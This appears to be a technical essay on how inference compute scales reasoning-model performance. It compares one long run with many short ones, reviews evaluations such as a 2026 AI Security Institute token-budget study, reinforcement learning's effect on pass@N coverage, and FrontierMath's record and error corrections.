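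A chain can also get stuck. Suppose 20% of runs start on a workable approach and solve the question, while the rest start on a hopeless one and never leave it. Longer runs still succeed only 20% of the time, but ten separate runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy rises when failed branches are cut from the text, which suggests that real chains have this problem to some degree.

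### Why a straight line can't settle it

Let F(t) be the probability that a run of t tokens fails to solve a given question. If N separate runs share the same t tokens, each gets t/N, and they all fail with probability F(t/N)^N. One long run and N short ones are equally good at every length only if

F(t) = e^(-λt)

with λ constant. The chance of success in the next thousand tokens is then the same however much the model has already written, and a long run is best-of-N sampling in all but name. If the chance grows as the work accumulates, one long run is better. If it shrinks, separate runs are better.

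The Weibull curve from the discussion of long tasks covers all three cases if it describes the time to success instead of the time to failure. If a run of t tokens fails with probability F(t) = exp(-(λt)^κ), splitting those tokens evenly among N independent runs multiplies the exponent by N^(1-κ). The table starts from a long run that succeeds half the time.

| Chance of success per token | One long run | Ten runs, each a tenth as long |
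|---|---|---|
| Shrinks (κ = 0.5) | 50% | 89% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Grows (κ = 2) | 50% | 7% |

A chart of score against the logarithm of tokens can look the same in all three cases. Each question has its turning point near t = 1/λ, and κ determines only how sharply its chance of success rises there, so evenly spaced turning points give a straight line with the same slope for any κ. The ranked-question model's fit to the o1 chart is therefore no evidence that o1 makes independent attempts internally. A better test is to divide a fixed total number of tokens among different numbers of runs.

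### One long run against ten short ones

The UK's AI Security Institute published such a test in June 2026. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, unusually large token budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The budgets count everything a model reads and writes. When the text in a run passed 130,000 tokens, the system replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it.

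Each model ran ten times on each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five runs, the system reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other five, it confirmed only that each answer had been saved. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model couldn't identify which one. The scoring therefore works like a perfect verifier wherever the grading is reliable.

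The table compares one run that can use the whole budget with ten runs that each get a tenth of it. The scores are averages over the six models, and the last column gives the total budget at which the ten runs begin to outscore the single run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs lead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | 219,000 |
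| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | 23,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million |

On Humanity's Last Exam, one long run did clearly worse than several fresh attempts. On FrontierMath, the two approaches scored almost the same near the full budget, as they would if the chance of success per token were constant. With smaller budgets, one long run did better.

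Whether one long run beats ten shorter ones can depend on the total number of tokens. Suppose a run needs half a million tokens of preparation, then has a constant chance of success per token until it reaches 3 million, and after that only repeats itself. With 5 million tokens in total, each of the ten runs ends before it can succeed, while a single run gets 2.5 million useful tokens. With 10 million, the ten runs get 5 million useful tokens in total, and the single run still gets only 2.5 million. The two options are equal at a total of 7.5 million. At 10 million, three runs would be better than either, with 7.5 million useful tokens.

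For FrontierMath, we can also compare the gains from a common starting point. McFadyen and colleagues report that raising the limit on a run from 1 million tokens, a common setting, to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. This raised the score from about 51% to 62.5%, while making ten runs of 1 million tokens raised it to 65.3%.

These figures are imprecise because the FrontierMath set had only twelve tasks. With six models, that makes 72 model-task pairs, so the gap between 0.625 and 0.653 is only two pairs. The tasks were also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

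The grading is another source of doubt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a language model compared each answer with the official one. In a check against two stronger models, it accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. The checked runs averaged about ten answers each, so at that rate ten runs would produce a false success on at most 5% of questions, well below the gain of 19 points. (A single observed error doesn't fix the rate very precisely.)

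The evidence from HealthBench is less convincing. The grader gave each reply a score, and a run counted as a success if its best reply reached 0.38. Measured against stronger models, the grader's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they were about as often too high as too low. They do cancel in an average score, but pass@10 needs only one success in ten. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a reply that deserved 0.2 would reach 0.38 about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such replies would reach it 92% of the time. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which reduces this effect, but grading noise could still explain part of the 28-point gain.

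### What a model does after a wrong answer

The long runs rarely used their whole budget. If a model submitted three equivalent answers in a row, the system ended the run. On Humanity's Last Exam, 46% of the runs with feedback ended this way, although the system had told the model that the answer was wrong. Only 4% ran out of tokens. A fresh run may start from a different idea, which helps explain why ten runs did so much better on this benchmark. The rule also makes the comparison less fair to long runs, since some might have found a new idea later.

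Feedback nevertheless helped models keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers within a run raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. Without feedback, a model that hasn't detected its mistake has little reason to change its answer. On FrontierMath, the gains were 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without it, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. A program can often test a mathematical answer, so the models may already have caught many of their mistakes with their Python tool.

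The gains from later answers within a run also leveled off sooner than the gains from independent runs usually do. On FrontierMath, the first three answers gave 90% of the total gain within a run. In Epoch AI's experiment with GPT-5 on a larger set of FrontierMath problems, it took about 16 independent runs to get 90% of the gain from 32. This contrast is only suggestive because the experiments used different tasks and settings, but it is consistent with a chain of thought that soon settles on one answer.

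A larger budget is therefore useful only if the run keeps producing something new. Raising the limit on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 points, as did raising it from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench.

Submitting the last answer of a run would lower the scores on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench in particular, models often gave a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one. A long run therefore needs a way to choose among its answers, as best-of-N does.

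### Newer models gain less from separate runs

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget. This may be partly because they already solve more tasks in one run and have less room to improve. But that can't explain why GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, as Claude Opus 4.6 also did on TerminalBench. Those models must have solved some tasks in long runs that they couldn't solve in a tenth of the tokens.

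The trend is plausible but weakly supported. With only six models, even the strongest of the five correlations, on TerminalBench, would arise by chance about 6% of the time if release date made no difference. The five correlations also aren't independent, because they all come from the same six models. If the trend is real, best-of-N with short runs will describe reasoning systems less accurately as they improve.

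### The best mix depends on the question

Before most of these models existed, researchers had found that the right balance varies between questions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, on the MATH benchmark. Asking existing models to correct themselves tended not to work, so the team trained PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one.

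They then divided 128 answers per question between sequential revisions and fresh attempts. Using only revisions worked best on the easier questions, while a mix worked best on the harder ones. Snell and colleagues suggest that revisions refine an answer that is already nearly right, while fresh attempts explore different approaches. Choosing the mix by difficulty beat ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

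Revision also turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. If that rate held at every step, only 24% of correct answers would remain correct through three more revisions. Snell and colleagues therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose from the whole sequence of answers. PaLM 2 is far weaker than current models, which learn during training to correct themselves, so these ratios are out of date.

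*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, compared the two approaches on a wider range of tasks. They gave GPT-4o up to 256 independent attempts or up to 32 sequential ones. Independent attempts worked better on the 2025 AIME, where the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Sequential attempts worked better on easy versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Neither approach helped much on hard versions.

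For o1, sequential attempts helped more than independent ones. But the comparison favoured sequential attempts, because after each wrong answer a critic that knew the correct one wrote advice for the next attempt. The critic was the same model and was not supposed to reveal the answer, but it could still point out where the attempt had gone wrong, whereas a perfect verifier in best-of-N sampling only accepts or rejects answers.

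In the same experiments, extra attempts only partly replaced training for longer reasoning. On 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, GPT-4o solved 13% of problems with one attempt and 35% with the best of five. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 96% with one attempt. GPT-4o would need far more than five attempts to match that, if it could at all.

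On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at least one of GPT-4o's five answers was correct on 74% of questions, close to the 78% that o3-mini averaged with one attempt. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that a model trained to pick the best of GPT-4o's answers would nearly match the best reasoning model. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o can do the reasoning.

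Longer answers are not always better. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens. For a single model, long answers were sometimes a sign of difficulty, since harder questions led to both more tokens and more mistakes. To get a scaling curve, experimenters therefore have to vary the token budget on the same questions, rather than plot scores against the number of tokens a model happens to use.

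### Many long runs at once

A system can also combine the two by making many long runs. The best-documented example is the version of o3 that OpenAI presented in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests with 6 samples per task in one setting and 1,024 in the other. The larger setting took 172 times the compute, almost exactly the ratio of the sample counts, so the extra compute went into more chains of reasoning, not longer ones. The chains were already long at the smaller setting, where 100 tasks took 33.5 million tokens, or about 56,000 per sample.

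Willison (2024) quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet as reporting that the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%. Going from 6 to 1,024 samples therefore added about 5 points for every tenfold increase and roughly halved the failures. This is parallel scaling in the strict sense, but the scores are not pass@N, because the system had to choose what to submit without seeing the correct solution.

It is uncertain how o3 chose its final answers, but it was rumoured to use a majority vote. If so, much of the gain from more samples could come from more reliable voting instead of rare successes. For example, if 35% of samples gave the correct answer and 30% gave the same wrong one, a vote among six would often fail, while a vote among 1,024 would succeed about 98% of the time. The rumour therefore doesn't imply that o3 rarely got the newly solved tasks right in a single attempt, as a participant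 in the LessWrong discussion *o3* inferred.

We also can't tell from this result how much using six samples improved on using one. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. But ARC Prize had tested a different version in December, so the gap between the April scores and the December result reflects a change of model as well as a change of compute.

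Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a commentary on the announcement, says that o1 pro mode, a more expensive version of o1, also relied on parallel generation. Published scores often leave out the details needed to separate the two kinds of compute. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources of benchmark results, including company reports and leaderboards, up to May 2026. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not give the number of independent runs per task.

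Companies differ in how much they disclose about their test settings. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking gave token limits, a maximum of 120 turns and eight runs per question for Humanity's Last Exam. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode built around parallel reasoning, gave neither a token limit nor a number of runs for the same test. Even when a number of runs is given, it is usually the number of times the evaluators repeated the test, not the number of reasoning chains the system used internally before submitting an answer.

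### Where the best-of-N model fits

Best-of-N is a floor for what a budget can achieve when a perfect verifier is available, because anyone can stop a run and start another. It is not a floor for one long run, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam show. The height of the floor also depends on the length of the runs. If a budget of B tokens pays for B/t runs of length t, they all fail with probability F(t)^(B/t). The best length is therefore the one with the largest value of

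-ln F(t) / t

which doesn't depend on B. In the earlier example with half a million tokens of preparation, the best length is 3 million tokens, the point at which the run starts to repeat itself. A system that can detect repetition could use it as a signal to start again.

The best-of-N model describes scaling fairly well when questions are self-contained, each run is long enough to finish, and extra compute is used for more runs. These conditions hold for Humanity's Last Exam with more than about 20,000 tokens per run. They also hold for the increase from 6 to 1,024 samples in the o3 test, although the method used to select answers there is unknown. On FrontierMath, the model roughly matches the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens even for a single run, but twelve tasks are too few to rule out coincidence.

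Best-of-N sampling is most misleading as a model of longer thinking on tasks where useful work builds up over a long run. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs that split a budget of 5 million tokens get only half a million each, and they do worse than one run that uses the whole budget. Measuring pass@N with runs that short would underestimate what the same model can do with the same total number of tokens, probably most of all for the newest models.

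## How does a better model move the curve?

Training changes p. A model can become more reliable on questions it already solves sometimes, or it can start to solve questions where p was close to zero. Both improvements raise pass@1, but they have opposite effects on the slope of the pass@N curve.

Suppose a model has p = 0.4 on five of a test's ten questions and p = 0.001 on the other five, so a single run scores about 20%. Training could raise the easier five to p = 0.8 or the harder five to p = 0.4, leaving the other five unchanged. Either way, a single run would then score about 40%.

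| N | Before training | Easy questions more reliable | Hard questions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 55% | 55% | ≈100% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 82% | ≈100% |

Pass@1 alone doesn't distinguish the two trained models. Greater reliability flattens the curve, because one run now achieves most of what ten runs did before, while ten or more runs score almost the same as they used to. If this training also lowered p to zero on the hard questions, the score would level off at 50%, and the untrained model would score much higher at N = 1,000.

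In the ranked-question model, a better model multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor, so both kinds of improvement happen together and the slope stays the same.

### Reinforcement learning and rare successes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a central method for training reasoning models. The model attempts questions with checkable answers, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In 2025, Yang Yue and co-authors questioned whether this expands what a model can solve. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), they found that trained models did better than their base models with one run but could solve fewer distinct problems with many runs. The pattern appeared across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task.

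Zhou looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. The table averages three training runs. The last column gives how many base-model runs would be needed to reach the trained model's score, found by interpolating the base model's curve on a logarithmic axis.

| N | Base model | Trained model | Equivalent base-model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
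| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 5 |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 13 |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 35 |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 92 |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 232 |

One run of the trained model succeeds about as often as five runs of the base model, but with 256 runs each, the trained model succeeds slightly less often. If training had raised the odds of success equally on every question, the trained model would have stayed ahead at every N.

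The crossover is small. All three trained models scored below the base model at 256 samples, but the average gap of 0.8 points is within the margin of error for three training runs. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the trained models were still ahead at 256 samples, with 97.2% against 96.2%. The shrinking lead on Omni-MATH is much clearer evidence than the crossover.

In theory, reinforcement learning doesn't have to lose rare successes. Zhou notes that if training could use the exact average reward on each question, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Multiplying the odds this way is the same as the uniform shift in the ranked-question model.

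Real training has to work from small samples. Zhou used GRPO, a common algorithm, which here drew eight answers per question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all eight answers are wrong, none is above average, and the question gives little or no signal. This happens 43% of the time at p = 0.1 and 92% of the time at p = 0.01. Updates from easier questions also change the same parameters and make the model's answers less varied, so a rare correct solution can disappear before training has rewarded it.

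To test this explanation, Zhou sorted 3,000 questions by the base model's success rate. On those with p between about 0.2% and 10%, pass@256 fell by 39 points after training, and the trained models failed on an average of 654 questions that the base model had solved. But Zhou's figures seem inconsistent. Another table gives only 201 lost questions across all difficulties, which is impossible if both counts describe the same set. Losing 654 of 3,000 questions is also hard to reconcile with an overall loss of 0.8 points on Omni-MATH, unless the 3,000 questions included a far larger share in this range than Omni-MATH does.

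Zhou's remedy is to first draw eight answers to each question from the base model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise, training on that question only penalises departures from the base model. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, so on this benchmark the trained model beat the base model at both ends of the curve.

Stopping early also helped. In a single trial, ordinary training reached a pass@1 of 25.0% and a pass@256 of 70.2% after 300 of its 1,000 steps. By the end, pass@1 was the same but pass@256 had dropped to 68.4%. If this result holds up, the last 700 steps reduced coverage without improving single answers.

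### Training for one run or for many

The loss of coverage also depends on what the training tries to maximise. If training slightly raises a question's log-odds of success, pass@N on that question rises by the increase multiplied by

Np(1 - p)^N

For N = 1, this factor is p(1 - p), which is largest at p = 0.5. For N = 100, it is largest at p ≈ 1%. Training to improve single answers therefore concentrates on different questions from training to improve the best of 100 answers.

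*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that a simple version of GRPO weights each question by p(1 - p), where p is the model's chance of answering it correctly in one sample. A question with p = 0.5 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.01. Shifting weight towards harder questions makes each update more informative but also noisier, because few samples on those questions succeed.

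Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied the balance between rewarding successes and penalising failures. Extra weight on successes quickly made the models' output less varied, because correct programs resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Extra weight on failures preserved the variety and brought fast early gains, but pass@100 later dropped. Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of a model's output and its coverage.

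Their own method, FADE, adjusts the weights during training. It reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. They also report that FADE had the best trade-off between accuracy and diversity on programming and mathematics tests. Loss of coverage therefore seems to result from particular training recipes, and better recipes can at least reduce it.

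### New solutions from better steps

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues cite several 2025 papers that found large gains in pass@N on artificial tasks built from simple skills. Their own experiment also supports this view. It used chains of operations in four algebraic systems, including a coded number line and the moves of a Rubik's Cube, but training rewarded only single operations.

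Each chain was sampled 128 times before and after training. Of the chains that the models had never solved before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average success rate among those 22.6% was about 60%.

Modest improvements in single steps can produce gains of this size. If training raises the success rate of each step from 30% to 70%, a two-step chain becomes about 5 times as likely to succeed, and a five-step chain about 69 times. The log-difficulty of every chain shrinks to about 30% of what it was, since ln 0.7 / ln 0.3 ≈ 0.3. This steepens the curve, just as splitting a task into checked parts does. If failures follow a power law, the tail exponent b becomes about 3.4 times as large.

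Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Wang and colleagues treat a task as beyond a model if 128 samples contain no success. A task that requires five steps in a row, each with a 30% success rate, would probably count as beyond the model, yet 10,000 samples would almost certainly contain a success. Training may therefore have made very rare solutions common rather than created new ones. Either way, a user who can draw only a few samples gets the same practical benefit.

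The training also made Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly avoided this. The results can be reconciled with Zhou's because coverage grew when training could often reward the parts of a solution, while rare solutions were at risk when training could reward only complete ones.

### How more training data can steepen the curve

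Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own answers, while in supervised training the model learns from answers supplied to it. Levi's *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* analyses a supervised case simple enough to solve with algebra.

In this setup, each question is a list of numbers, and its correct answer varies randomly around a weighted sum of them, much more for some questions than for others. The learner estimates the weights from D training examples, each showing one random answer, and uses them to predict the answer to a new question. The test draws N fresh answers to that question and counts a success if at least one lands very close to the prediction. In ordinary repeated sampling, the model's answers vary and the correct answer is fixed, but Levi shows that reversing these roles doesn't change the tail exponent.

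The chance of success on one try is approximately proportional to

√τ × e^(-B²τ/(2σ²))

Here τ is the precision of the question's answers, which is low when they are widely scattered. B is the error in the predicted average, and σ sets the overall scale of the scatter.

A question can therefore be hard because its answers are so scattered that few land near any prediction, or because the prediction is far from where the answers cluster. Training can fix only bad predictions. The scattered questions produce a tail exponent that depends on how many questions have very low precision, and more data doesn't change that exponent.

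The tail exponent for the badly predicted questions is inversely proportional to the average squared error of the predictions. With plenty of data, this error falls as 1/D, so the exponent grows in proportion to D. At large N, the smaller of the two exponents determines the slope, because the failures it describes disappear more slowly.

Suppose the scatter alone gives an exponent of 3, and the prediction errors give an exponent of 1 after 1,000 training examples. The observed exponent is then 1 at 1,000 examples, 2 at 2,000 and 3 at 3,000. At those three sizes, making ten times as many tries divides the failure rate by 10, 100 and 1,000. Training beyond 3,000 examples still lowers the failure rate somewhat, but no longer steepens the curve. Levi concludes that developers should put compute into training until the exponent stops rising, and then into more tries.

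Levi found the same rise and levelling off in two small experiments. One used images that people had labelled inconsistently. In the other, a small language model learned grade-school mathematics from up to 6,309 solutions written by a larger model. The increase in the exponent from the smallest to the largest Pythia model also fits the theory, but doesn't show whether language models have such a limit. Levi expects a stronger architecture could raise the limit.

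### Does today's pass@N predict tomorrow's pass@1?

If training mainly makes rare successes reliable, a model's successor should solve in a single run the questions that the model solves at least once in many runs. In the ranked-question model, one run of the new model matches N runs of the old one if training multiplies the odds on every question by about 1.8N. For N = 32, the factor is 56.

Even then, the two models wouldn't solve the same questions. If a = 0.1 and the old model scores 20 with a single run, 32 runs of the old model and one run of the new model would both score about 59. About nine of the new model's successes would be on questions the old model missed in all 32 runs. So even a uniform improvement should produce some newly solved questions.

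Epoch AI proposed a test of this idea in October 2025, when the best single run had solved 29% of FrontierMath's three lower tiers and all the models together had solved 57% at least once. It estimated that the combined total would stay below 70% even with further runs of those models. It projected that a single run would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, and suggested checking how much of the gain came from problems that some model had already solved, which would indicate better reliability, and how much came from new ones, which would indicate an advance in capability.

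Single-run scores soon rose. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Epoch AI measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, more than GPT-5 achieved in 32 runs. GPT-5.4 Pro must have solved at least about 10 problems that GPT-5 missed every time. But its score was still below 57%, so other models may already have solved all of those problems.

For Tier 4, the hardest problems, we can use Epoch AI's reports to separate old successes from new ones. The last row compares GPT-6 Astra's score on a corrected version of the benchmark with all problems solved up to the release of GPT-5.4.

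| Model | Problems solved | Solved before by some model | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | 8 of 48 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (corrected version) | 40 of 41 | at most 20 | at least 20 |

New models were much more likely to solve a problem if an earlier model had solved it. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that some model had solved before, but 4 of the other 35. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of the 18 previously solved problems and 1 of the other 30.

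But past successes were a poor guide to how high the score could go. GPT-5.2 Pro solved more problems in one run than all earlier runs of all models combined, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly every problem in the tier.

### The corrected benchmark

Errors in FrontierMath complicate this history. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in the three lower tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. Together, these make up 42% of the original 350 problems. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI had allowed for an error rate of 10%.

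A third of the problems had fatal errors, so even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. The estimated ceiling of 70% may therefore have reflected faulty problems as much as the models' limits.

The errors also weaken Epoch AI's check of the ceiling, in which GPT-5 failed 100 more times on each of ten unsolved problems. If a third of the 290 problems were faulty and no model had matched their official answers, they would make up more than three quarters of the 125 unsolved problems, and seven or eight of the ten retested would have been impossible to get right.

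All models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, and their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not directly comparable.

However, the correction can't explain all of the progress on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. At least 20 of these 40 were problems that no model had solved by the time of GPT-5.4. The correction changed at most 12 of those previously unsolved problems, so at least 8 of them were unchanged.

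OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a score for the three lower tiers. A model that solves almost all of Tier 4 very probably exceeds 70% on them too, since GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the lower tiers than on Tier 4. But Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a split between old and new problems for those tiers, so its proposed test remains incomplete.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of its solutions, which may have given its models an advantage, but the evidence for this is weak. On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 55% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4 in OpenAI's comparison, so access to the solutions can't account for most of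 the progress.

### Whose ceiling was it?

Epoch AI's estimate concerned only the models and tools available in October 2025, so later models don't refute it. A new model has a different distribution of p, and therefore a different ceiling on the same benchmark.

The original data already showed the effect of tools. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a new Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. The token budget may have mattered too. GPT-5 scored 25% with Epoch AI's usual limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens, although scores also vary by chance from run to run.

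More runs of the same model added much less variety. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved.
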